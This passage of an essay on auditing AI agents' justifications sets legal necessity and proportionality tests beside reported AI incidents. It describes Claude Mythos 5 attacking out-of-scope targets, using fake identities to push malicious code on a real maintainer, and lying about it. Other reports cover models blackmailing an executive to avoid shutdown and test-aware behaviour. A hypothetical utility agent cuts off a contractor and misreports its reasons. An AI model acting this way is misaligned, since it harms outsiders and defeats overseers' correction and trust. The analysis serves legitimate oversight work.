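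The research model's belief also affected what it did, since it stopped every time its own reasoning stated that the target was real. Its case also shows that a single run can be very misleading. In July, Anthropic praised the model for recognising a real target and stopping unprompted, and called this the behaviour it most wanted to see, according to Forkast. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It might have stopped in more of them if they had continued, but the original decision was probably lucky.

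Letting the research model end the exercise had a much larger effect. Anthropic gave it a command for doing so and promised not to penalise it for using the command with a valid justification. The model then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. It may therefore have attacked partly because it had no approved way to stop.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and stopped 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The other two models showed the same pattern, which suggests that an agent's recent actions can outweigh an instruction it has already received.

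Resampling has its own weaknesses. Edited transcripts and simulated responses cannot perfectly reproduce the original conditions. A replay that starts partway through also includes the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic could not check them all by hand. Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That preference seems mistaken for this question, because both methods depend on the model's account of itself, which was what was in dispute. Anthropic also has the most confidence in its graders when it compares results under different conditions, as in resampling.

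Courts cannot rerun a decision. Even under *Arlington Heights*, a judge has to infer from documents, timing and testimony what officials would have done without the forbidden motive. Anthropic could test the alternative by replaying the incident, but the result was a rate, and a court usually has to judge a single act. The research model did stop on the occasion that mattered to the company it recognised. Someone deciding whether to keep using the model should care more about the 94.5% of replays in which it did not stop.

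### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's fifth method was interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, translates this activity into a paragraph of text. Another, the template lens, measures how closely the model's activity resembles the pattern that normally precedes a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced text indicating that the environment was real, although the model's surrounding words did not suggest this. When the model described its environment as simulated, the second tool found slightly more activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" (11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text).

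Both results suggest unspoken doubts, but Anthropic treats them as inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the lens only scores single words. In the 4% of follow-up answers where the autoencoder's output suggested that Mythos 5 was rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing", the model was writing a justification for continuing. The output may therefore have described the text accurately without revealing any hidden motive.

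This is the closest real equivalent to Hadfield's loan officer in a brain scanner. A reliable scan could help show whether someone believed the justification they gave, but these tools are not yet that reliable.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

Mythos 5 was also responsible for most of the misconduct in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. This time, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

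UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs involving seven models. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's 17 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

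In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The Record noted that the agent's main strategy was social, whereas in Anthropic's incidents the models mostly exploited technical weaknesses.

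The agent told people something very different from what it wrote privately. When a reviewer identified the code as malicious, the agent denied it from its account and a second account vouched for the code, according to Red Sky Alliance, a security firm. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under another new identity. In its chain of thought, it called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise.

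The agent had written the code to do harm, so its denial was a lie, but its claim that the maintainer was a character may have been biased reasoning. That claim also helped to excuse the lie, since lying to a character in an exercise wrongs nobody. Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

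In August, the institute was more careful than Anthropic had been in July. It wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

### What the replays found

The institute published its follow-up on 23 October, alongside Anthropic's. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run, starting just before the agent submitted its code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers first removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

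The investigators used each version of the summary in two ways. In some runs, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI simulated the responses, so nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers then added a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

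An auditor who had only questioned the agent would have concluded that it understood the harm and would stop. Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depended partly on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

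These results look worse than Anthropic's, in which one blunt line stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. The placement of the information may partly explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model had read, while the institute put its additions in a long summary that also described the attack so far. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that an operator would normally put scope limits in the main instructions.

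The investigators also examined the models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 types they considered clearly invalid. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. Another was the circular argument that the exercise must have a solution and attacking the maintainer was the only route left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 also cited the year 2026 as evidence of a fake environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

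Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 had merely been confused, some of its errors should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. It also made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motivation was probably to complete the task, though they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect.

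This rationale is unusually hard to test because every safe replay is a simulation. A model that writes "this is simulated" during a replay is correct, even if the same words were false during the incident. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its main comparison because the model recognised simulations too often. In a broader evaluation with 100 invented scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. Mythos 5 did so in less than 10%, so this problem affects the findings about Mythos 5 less.

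In that evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. In September, Anthropic had reported on its own simulated exercise, in which an AI auditor tried to provoke misconduct and any severely harmful action counted. The rates there were 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 did much worse than the other two models in both tests, but neither test's rates can be applied to ordinary use.

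The improvement in newer models also has two possible explanations. They may behave better, or they may be better at recognising that someone is testing them. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, a test of whether it would act as intended, in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the improvement came from training and how much from awareness of being tested.

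The utility's engineer could have the same difficulty. If her agent recognises a replay of the events at 02:10 as a test and suspends only one account, she will not know whether it would have suspended only one that night.

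## Necessity and whether a less harmful option existed

Even with a perfect replay, the engineer could learn only whether the odd log-ins influenced her agent's decision, not whether the agent had to cut off the whole contractor because of them. The agent claims in its note that nothing else would have worked. Governments have long made similar claims in court, and courts test them under the law of self-defence, the law on excuses for breaking international obligations, and the law of individual rights.

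### The Caroline

In 1837 Britain faced a rebellion in Canada. The Caroline, a privately owned American steamer, was carrying men and munitions to rebels on Navy Island, in British territory. On 29 December British forces attacked the ship at its dock in the United States, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. At least one American died.

Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still quote this phrase, but the lines that follow it are more useful to an auditor. In those lines, reproduced in the Cambridge lecture handout *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017), Webster required Britain to show why it would not have been enough to warn the people on board the *Caroline*, wait for daylight, try to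 separate the innocent from the guilty, or seize and hold the ship. Britain's envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the test and argued that the facts met it.

Green, in *Docking the Caroline*, compares Webster's words with what states have done since 1945 and concludes that the modern test is a little looser. A state must have had no reasonable alternative to force, but it need not try negotiation first if that would be pointless or too slow. In 1981 the Seychelles fought off a group of mercenaries, apparently without considering anything except force, and the members of the UN Security Council commended it. Several governments condemned South Africa's 1986 raids on its neighbours partly because peace talks were under way. Green treats a failure to try peaceful means as strong but not conclusive evidence against necessity.

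The threat must also still exist. The United States justified its actions against Nicaragua in the 1980s by pointing to Nicaraguan help for rebels in El Salvador. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, rejected the claim that these actions were necessary, because they had begun months after El Salvador's government had completely repulsed the rebels' main offensive.

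### The American attacks on Iran's oil platforms

The International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) arose from two American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and three days later the US Navy attacked the first platforms. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship, and four days later the navy attacked two more groups of platforms. The United States argued that diplomacy had not worked and that force was "the only option left".

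The United States also asked the judges to allow it some discretion, arguing that it had decided in good faith what its security required. The judges refused. Their judgment, reproduced in the case-law database WorldCourts, calls the requirement of necessity in self-defence "strict and objective", so an honest belief that the attacks were necessary was not enough. American courts take nearly the opposite approach when they review the actions of American officials, because they start by presuming good faith.

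The American claim failed first because the United States could not prove that Iran had attacked it. The judges found its satellite pictures of the supposed launch site too unclear. A Kuwaiti officer had seen a missile pass overhead, but he had not seen the launch and gave his statement ten years later. Mines found near the damaged warship had serial numbers matching those on Iranian mines, but the judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" because both sides in the war had been laying mines. They did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile, since the burden of proof was on the United States.

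The judges then assumed, for the sake of argument, that the first group of platforms had the military role the United States alleged. They still found the attacks unnecessary, and they mentioned two facts in particular:

- The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines and attacks on shipping, but there was no evidence that it had ever complained about military activity on the platforms.
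- American forces had attacked one platform, known as R-4, as a "target of opportunity" that they had not previously identified as a military target.

The first fact is weaker evidence than the second. A government might keep quiet about a target because it plans to strike it, but it would find it hard to argue that destroying a platform was the only way to stop the attacks if nobody had picked that platform out beforehand. Both facts are hard to explain away because they concern what the United States did before it had to justify itself. An auditor at the water utility could similarly check whether the agent had ever flagged the contractor's access as a danger before 02:10.

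Rejecting a justification does not by itself decide what the actor owes. Iran still did not win the case, because it had sued under a treaty protecting trade between the two countries, and no oil trade between them depended on the platforms at the time of the attacks.

### Hungary and the Danube dams

Self-defence is a response to an attacker. The contractor may have attacked nobody, so a closer comparison is the plea of necessity, which a state can use to excuse breaking an obligation to a country that has done it no wrong. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, allows the plea only under strict conditions:

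- The act was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- It did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation itself does not exclude the plea.
- The state did not contribute to the situation.

The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of these conditions in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended its share of the work and later abandoned much of it, pleading a "state of ecological necessity". It feared for wildlife, groundwater and Budapest's drinking water.

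The judges readily accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but not that the peril had been established. In June 1989 a committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported that there was too little data to evaluate the environmental effects. The judges held that fear of a possible peril was not enough, and that a distant danger could count as imminent only if the evidence at the time showed it was certain to arrive.

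The judges also named alternatives. Hungary could have regularly tipped gravel into the river below the dam to make up for erosion, or treated river water to supply Budapest with drinking water. At Gabčíkovo, it could have built works on its own territory to control how much water went down each channel. Negotiations that might have changed the project were already under way. Treating the water would clearly have cost more, but the judges held that this did not decide the question.

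Finally, Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. It had asked to slow the work down in 1983 and to speed it up in 1989, then suspended it three months later. Even a real emergency would therefore not have excused Hungary. Without this rule, a state could neglect a problem until breaking its promise was the only option left and then plead an emergency. The rule still seems hard on a country that was changing its whole system of government, and the judges acknowledged the difficulty.

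A party that successfully pleads necessity can still owe compensation. The judges noted that Hungary's plea implied its conduct would otherwise have been unlawful, and Hungary accepted that it would still have to compensate its partner. An agent's note that nothing else would have worked likewise implies that a total cut-off needs an excuse. Even if the note is true, the contractor could reasonably ask the utility to cover its losses.

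### Less intrusive measures

Courts that protect individual rights apply a less strict version of the test. In *R v Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a law limiting a right should impair it as little as possible. In the UK Supreme Court's leading case, *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank because its services might help Iran's nuclear programme. The majority struck the order down, largely because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank when others posed a similar risk.

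Lord Reed dissented from that result, but later courts have adopted his statement of the test. A judge first asks whether the aim is important enough, then whether the measure is rationally connected to it, and then whether a less intrusive measure could have been used "without unacceptably compromising" the aim. The judge balances the harms last. Lord Reed warned that a judge with any imagination can nearly always think of something slightly milder, so courts should allow the government some discretion.

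An auditor should be as strict with an AI agent about cost as the judges were with Hungary, because saving money or effort is a poor reason to harm an outsider. Lord Reed's warning matters more when deciding which alternatives the agent should have considered. If a team of specialists needs a week to think of a milder response, the agent did not act wrongly by missing it at 02:10.

### The audit at the utility

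These tests differ in strictness, but an auditor can use what they share as a procedure:

1. Name the threat and the evidence for it at the time.
2. List the options that the agent knew about or that its permissions and operating rules gave it.
3. For each rejected option, state the reason and check it against the logs.
4. Check whether the agent, or whoever set it up, helped to create the emergency.

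The burden of proof should fall on the utility, since it relies on the note. Under the approach in the oil platforms case, a utility with a missing log would have failed to prove necessity, whereas Zhao's scheme for auditing claims about agents would give the verdict "undecidable".

In the version of the case where a technician was working on a new phone, the agent had a roster listing her for that night. The log shows three log-ins from an unfamiliar device, all on one account, and no commands to any pump. An attack was therefore possible but not imminent, so the note fails at the first step. The auditor should still check the remaining steps, as the judges did with the platforms, because others may disagree with the auditor about the threat.

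The agent had at least three alternatives. One was to require users to log in with a second factor, such as a code from their phone, as well as a password.

| Option at 02:10 | What it would have achieved | What could justify rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the one account | Locked out whoever was using it and kept the stations' monitoring on | Signs that an intruder could use the contractor's other accounts |
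| Require a second login factor | Kept out anyone who had only stolen passwords | Signs that an intruder was already logged in or controlled the users' phones |
| Call the engineer, who answers within ten minutes | Let a person decide by 02:20 | Signs that serious damage was likely within ten minutes |

Nothing in the log supports any of the reasons in the last column, so the claim of necessity fails here too. The agent could also have combined the options by suspending the account, requiring codes for new log-ins on the others and then calling the engineer. An auditor who considers each option separately may find a gap in every one and wrongly conclude that a total cut-off was the only option left.

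Suppose that an intruder had stolen all of the contractor's passwords and registered his own phone to receive the codes, and that the agent could see this at 02:10. Neither suspending one account nor requiring the codes would have stopped him. If he could have damaged the pumps within minutes, a total cut-off was probably necessary, but only until the engineer answered. She could have had someone watch the two stations on site or found a safe way to restore monitoring. The agent never called her, and the cut-off lasted five hours. Its note might justify the first ten minutes, but it contains no reason for the other four hours and fifty minutes.

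At the fourth step, an auditor may find that someone other than the agent was responsible. If the first alert came at 23:40 and the agent left it in the backlog, the agent helped create the emergency. But if the utility had never given the agent permission to suspend individual accounts, the utility was responsible for the lack of a milder option. Article 25 treats a state as one actor, so it does not have to separate these cases, but an auditor does, because retraining the agent would not fix a missing permission.

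In one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the model was likewise only partly responsible for its situation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It then tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command did not work, through no fault of the model's. Neither problem made it necessary to break into a third party's machine, because nobody would have been harmed if the model had stopped.

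### Models that treat blackmail as necessary

Models have also chosen harmful acts after reasoning as though they had no alternative. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in scenarios set at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model controlled a company's email and could send messages without anyone's approval. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair.

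Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In one published example, GPT-4.5 reasoned that the threat to its existence was imminent and that it had to act immediately. Instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it. The survey material in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which is based on Anthropic's account, attributes the harmful acts to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. These acts included corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death.

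Some of this conduct would pass a narrow necessity test. The shutdown was imminent within the story, and Lynch and colleagues had deliberately left the models few acceptable ways to prevent it, so a model might have been right that only blackmail would work. But the company had not asked the model to keep itself running no matter what, and the model could always have accepted the shutdown. An action is necessary only in relation to an aim, so the auditor has to decide whether the agent was entitled to pursue that aim before she looks at its options. Article 25 includes this step by requiring an essential interest, and Lord Reed included it by starting with the importance of the objective.

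The case of the utility's agent raises the same issue less dramatically. Cutting off the contractor may well have been the only way to clear the backlog by 03:00, but clearing it was not important enough to justify disconnecting two pumping stations.

The blackmail rates come from contrived scenarios and from models that developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often current models would resort to blackmail. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about newer models. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 used necessity more strangely, citing the lack of other options as evidence that its target was not real in its circular argument about the open-source maintainer. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the UK AI Security Institute's replays, so not all newer models respond this way when they lack other options.

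### Adding an option and running the case again

The main difficulty with a necessity audit is that the agent writes both the list of options and the account of how urgent the situation was. Governments do this too, but they usually have an opponent who can fill in what they left out. Webster did this in the Caroline case, and Slovakia, which took over Czechoslovakia's side of the dam dispute, argued that engineers could have modified the project. At 02:10 the agent had no opponent. If it leaves the option of suspending only one account out of its note, a manager reading the note the next morning may not realise that anything is missing.

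If an agent had no milder option, an auditor can add one and re-run the agent from the same point. This is a more direct test of whether the missing option mattered than any court could run. Anthropic did this when it gave its research model an approved way to end the exercise, and the model then gave up every time.

The engineer at the utility could rerun the decision with a line added to what the agent read at 02:10, reminding it that it may suspend individual accounts. If it then suspends only one account in most runs, it had probably overlooked that option. Its note was still wrong, but the reminder would be an easy way to prevent a repeat. If the agent still cuts off the whole contractor and gives a specific reason, such as signs of an intruder on a second account, she can check that reason against the log. If its reasons change from run to run while the cut-off stays the same, the claim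 of necessity probably had little influence on the decision.

The added line could also influence the agent by suggesting what the engineer wants. She can check for this by reminding the agent of an unhelpful option in other runs, such as restarting the log-in server. If the agent takes whichever option she mentions, it has not shown that it would choose the milder response on its merits.

She can test urgency in the same way, by telling the agent that the engineer on call answers within ten minutes or that the tanks hold enough water for six hours. Webster's "no moment for deliberation" means something different for software, because a language model can compare a dozen alternatives in a minute, when a person may not have time to think of any. So an agent could plausibly claim that it had no time to wait for a person, but seldom that it had no time to consider suspending one account.

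These replays show what the agent would have chosen, but not whether that choice would have worked. The judges in the Danube case had the same problem, since they named gravel as an alternative without trying it in the river. The utility can do somewhat better by building a test copy of its network, suspending the one account and having a security specialist try to get in. The result will still depend on the skill of the intruder the specialist imitates, so the auditor should set that skill level based on what the agent could see at 02:10.

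## Proportionality and whether the gain justified the harm

Even if the auditor finds that only a total cut-off would have kept an intruder out, the agent may have been wrong to impose one, because being unable to monitor two pumping stations could have been worse than the attack. Lawyers treat this as a question of proportionality, a term they use for three different tests.

### Three tests with the same name

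In the law of self-defence, proportionality compares the force a state uses with its aim of stopping an attack. The International Court of Justice applied this test in the oil platforms case. In April 1988, a mine damaged a single American ship and killed nobody. The United States responded by attacking two Iranian frigates and several other vessels as well as the platforms. The judges held that neither the whole operation nor the attack on the platforms alone was proportionate. They thought the smaller attack of October 1987 might have been proportionate if it had been necessary.

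Humanitarian law, which regulates how the parties to a war fight, has its own test in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. (Article 51 of the UN Charter, under which states report self-defence to the Security Council, is a different provision.) The Protocol prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in their study of customary humanitarian law, conclude that the rule applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), even harm that is not excessive is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise it. The rule covers only attacks on lawful military targets, as CCDCOE's *Proportionality*, an entry in an online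 guide to cyber law, notes, so someone who aims at civilians cannot defend the attack by pointing to what it gained.

In cases about individual rights, the court asks whether the benefit of a measure outweighs the harm to the people whose rights it limits. This was the last of Lord Reed's four questions in the Iranian bank case.

| Test | What it compares | Who judges | Information and viewpoint |
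|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | Force used, against the aim of stopping the attack | Other states, the Security Council and occasionally an international court | Evidence produced afterwards, which a court assesses for itself |
| Humanitarian law | Expected civilian harm, against the expected military advantage | The commander, and possibly a court later | What a reasonable person in the commander's position would have expected |
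| Rights review | Harm to a right, against the benefit of the measure | A court, which leaves the government some discretion | Evidence before the court, seen from the viewpoint of the constitution or rights treaty |

An action can pass one test and fail another. A state might use no more force than it needs to repel an invasion and still cause excessive civilian deaths by bombing a bridge.

None of these tests was written for a water utility's software, but the viewpoint in humanitarian law suits the agent's note well. "The harm was small" describes the outcome, whereas the auditor should ask what the agent could have expected at 02:10. If it never checked how much water the tanks held, the five uneventful hours were partly luck. Likewise, a pump failure that night that nobody could have foreseen would not make the decision disproportionate.

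Humanitarian law gives less guidance on how much harm is too much. Practitioners' definitions of "excessive" range from harm that is unreasonable to harm that shocks the conscience. Rights lawyers have tried harder to describe how to weigh the harm against the gain.

### Alexy's weight formula

The best-known attempt is by the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Alexy (2014) explains in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* that German judges first reject measures that do not serve their aim at all, such as a law that made falconers pass a shooting exam. They also reject measures harsher than necessary. They weigh the competing interests last, following what he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one interest, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

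Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, turns this into a formula, in which 1 is the interest harmed and 2 is the interest protected:

W = (I1 × W1 × R1) / (I2 × W2 × R2)

- I is the intensity of the harm. For the protected interest, this means the harm it would have suffered if the decision-maker had not acted.
- W1 and W2 are the abstract weights of the two interests, meaning how much each matters in general. Life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the freedom to do as one likes.
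- R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side.

Intensity and abstract weight can each be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Reliability is 1 if the assumptions are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. The measure is disproportionate if W is above 1 and justified if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the result is a stalemate and the decision-maker may choose either way.

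In one of Alexy's examples, the satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic army officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. Germany's Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious interference with free speech (4). The first insult was one of a series of silly jokes about people's birth names, so it harmed the officer moderately at most (2). The ratio of interference to harm is 4/2 = 2, and the magazine did not have to pay for that insult. The second insult seriously humiliated him (4). That makes the ratio 4/4 = 1, so the court upheld that part of the award.

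The scale doubles at each step because Alexy thinks rights become disproportionately harder to override as the harm to them grows. He illustrates this with life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street. On a finer nine-step version of the scale, which runs from 1 to 256, the prisoner's freedom outweighs the clean street by 256 to 1.

The formula can also be used to work out how serious an interference a given justification can support. When the same court upheld the ban on cannabis, it described the legislature's factual assumptions as only "maintainable", which Alexy scores at 1/2. If the two interests have equal abstract weight, even a serious danger to public health counts for no more than 4 × 1/2 = 2, so the ban could be constitutional only if its interference with liberty was no more than moderate. Alexy's second law of balancing states the general principle that the heavier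 the interference, the more certain its factual basis must be.

### The numbers for the cut-off

At the utility, the harmed and protected interests are both a safe water supply, so both have the highest abstract weight (4). Losing monitoring at two of twelve stations for five hours was a moderate interference (2) and was certain to happen (1), so the harmed interest scores 2 × 4 × 1 = 8. An attack on the pumps would have been serious (4), so the protected interest scores 4 × 4 × R, where R depends on the evidence for the attack.

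| Evidence for an attack | R | Protected interest | W | Verdict on the total cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1 | 16 | 0.5 | Justified |
| Plausible | 1/2 | 8 | 1 | Stalemate |
| Not evidently false | 1/4 | 4 | 2 | Disproportionate |

Whether the cut-off was justified depends on R. It was justified if the agent could see that an intruder had stolen all of the contractor's passwords. If the agent had only three log-ins from a new phone and a roster with the technician's name on it, its evidence was in the bottom row at best.

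In its note, by contrast, the agent treats the attack as certain and the harm as light. Those inputs give (1 × 4 × 1) / (4 × 4 × 1) = 0.25, an eighth of the figure in the bottom row. An auditor should be particularly suspicious of R, because an agent inclined to act can raise it by interpreting ambiguous evidence in one direction. Claude Mythos 5 did something similar in the 2026 incidents, and Anthropic's check would work here too. The engineer could have a fresh copy of the model grade the log-ins.

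Under the formula, the agent could also have suspended one account on the weak evidence in the bottom row, because that would have been a light interference and (1 × 4 × 1) / (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 1. This seems right, because people often take small precautions on a hunch, and it would be odd to make a security system wait for proof before doing the same.

However, R is not a probability. A one per cent chance of an attack and a twenty per cent chance might both be "not evidently false", and both would then score 1/4. An agent that guards a network for years will see thousands of faint signs of an attack, and because R cannot go below 1/4, the agent would act on too many of them. For frequent decisions, the utility would do better to estimate how often such log-ins are hostile.

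### Incommensurable values and false precision

Many lawyers doubt that this kind of weighing is rational. Alexy quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought judges weigh "either arbitrarily or unreflectively" because no rational standard exists. One version of the objection is that the values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. For example, an insult and a fine of 12,000 marks cannot be measured in the same units.

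Alexy replies that judges compare how much the insult and the money each matter from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. This gives judges a common standard to argue about. Ríos Carrillo, in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, also thinks proportionality can survive the problem, but criticises both its defenders and its critics.

Alexy's reply is reasonable for a court, but a utility has no constitution. The problem is small as long as the gain and the harm are both measured in safe water. If the auditor adds the contractor's lost business, she needs a document that ranks it against the water supply, such as the utility's licence or its operating rules. Without one, the agent chooses the ranking itself, and its owners may disagree with that ranking.

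The other main objection is false precision. *Proportionality*, a working paper on human rights courts, criticizes the whole method as a misguided quest for precision and objectivity. The utility's figures partly support this objection. If the auditor numbered the three grades 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the middle row of the table would give 2 / (3 × 1/2), or about 1.33. The cut-off would change from a stalemate to disproportionate, even though the facts of that night were the same.

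Alexy accepts that such judgements are too crude for exact measurement. He writes that the numbers stand for statements such as "the interference is serious", each of which somebody has to defend by argument. On this view, the formula lists the claims that need defending. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* adds that the critique of balancing has practical force only if critics can offer a convincing alternative. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* offers a narrower defence, arguing that the formula is only a partly accurate description of the German court's decisions, so a flaw in the formula need not be a flaw in proportionality itself.

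The checklist reading is the most useful for an audit. The auditor should give each grade in words, with the evidence for it, and then check whether moving any one grade by a step would change the verdict. In the utility case it often would, and she should report that. Asking the agent to fill in the six values would be much less useful, since a language model can produce six plausible numbers to support any conclusion.

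*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes a further objection, the worry that courts take over the legislature's central role when they weigh interests. Alexy answers that the legislature may decide as it likes in a stalemate. But legislators have that discretion because voters elected them, a justification that doesn't apply to the agent. The utility should therefore decide beforehand what the agent must do in a stalemate, and the safest rule is to take the smaller step and call the engineer.

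### Whether models weigh the same facts consistently

An AI's stated weighing of gain against harm is worth auditing only if the weighing affects the decision. If the decision changes when the facts stay the same, that is one sign that the weighing does not affect it.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, changed only the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in a game against a rival for control of a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so it could destroy its rival and win without risking retaliation. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance and let the model choose only the last move, on a scale from doing nothing to a nuclear launch. The prompt never mentioned civilians or ethics. Each model faced each situation 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

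The table gives the percentage of runs in which three of the models launched.

| Alpha's position | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English / Japanese | Claude Opus 4.6, English / Japanese | Gemini Pro 3.1, English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97 / 90 | 90 / 43 | 100 / 100 |
| Level | 93 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Winning easily | 40 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 53 / 13 |

The bottom row is the easiest to judge. Alpha was going to win anyway, so destroying its rival gained it almost nothing, and the launch would fail any test of proportionality. Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese runs.

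In a follow-up on this easy win, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Telling Sonnet to reason in English also more than doubled its original English launch rate of 40%, although the instruction added no facts about the game.

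Touchent found that Sonnet launched less often when its reasoning used moral vocabulary. In the English runs of the easy win, it launched in one of the 13 runs whose reasoning contained words such as "civilians" and in 11 of the 17 others. He takes this as a sign that the moral language reflected how the model was reasoning and was not a justification added later. The evidence for that is weak because the answer format put the action before the reasoning, so the model wrote the moral words after choosing, unless it had already reasoned out of sight.

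The rates do not predict what a model would advise a real government, because Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts and the models were told that their leaders expected them to win. The comparison between languages is still informative, particularly because Gemini, which translated none of the prompts, showed the same effect.

Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. The researchers varied the country the model advised and added sentences about the threat, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each model every prompt five times, shuffling the order of the options each time.

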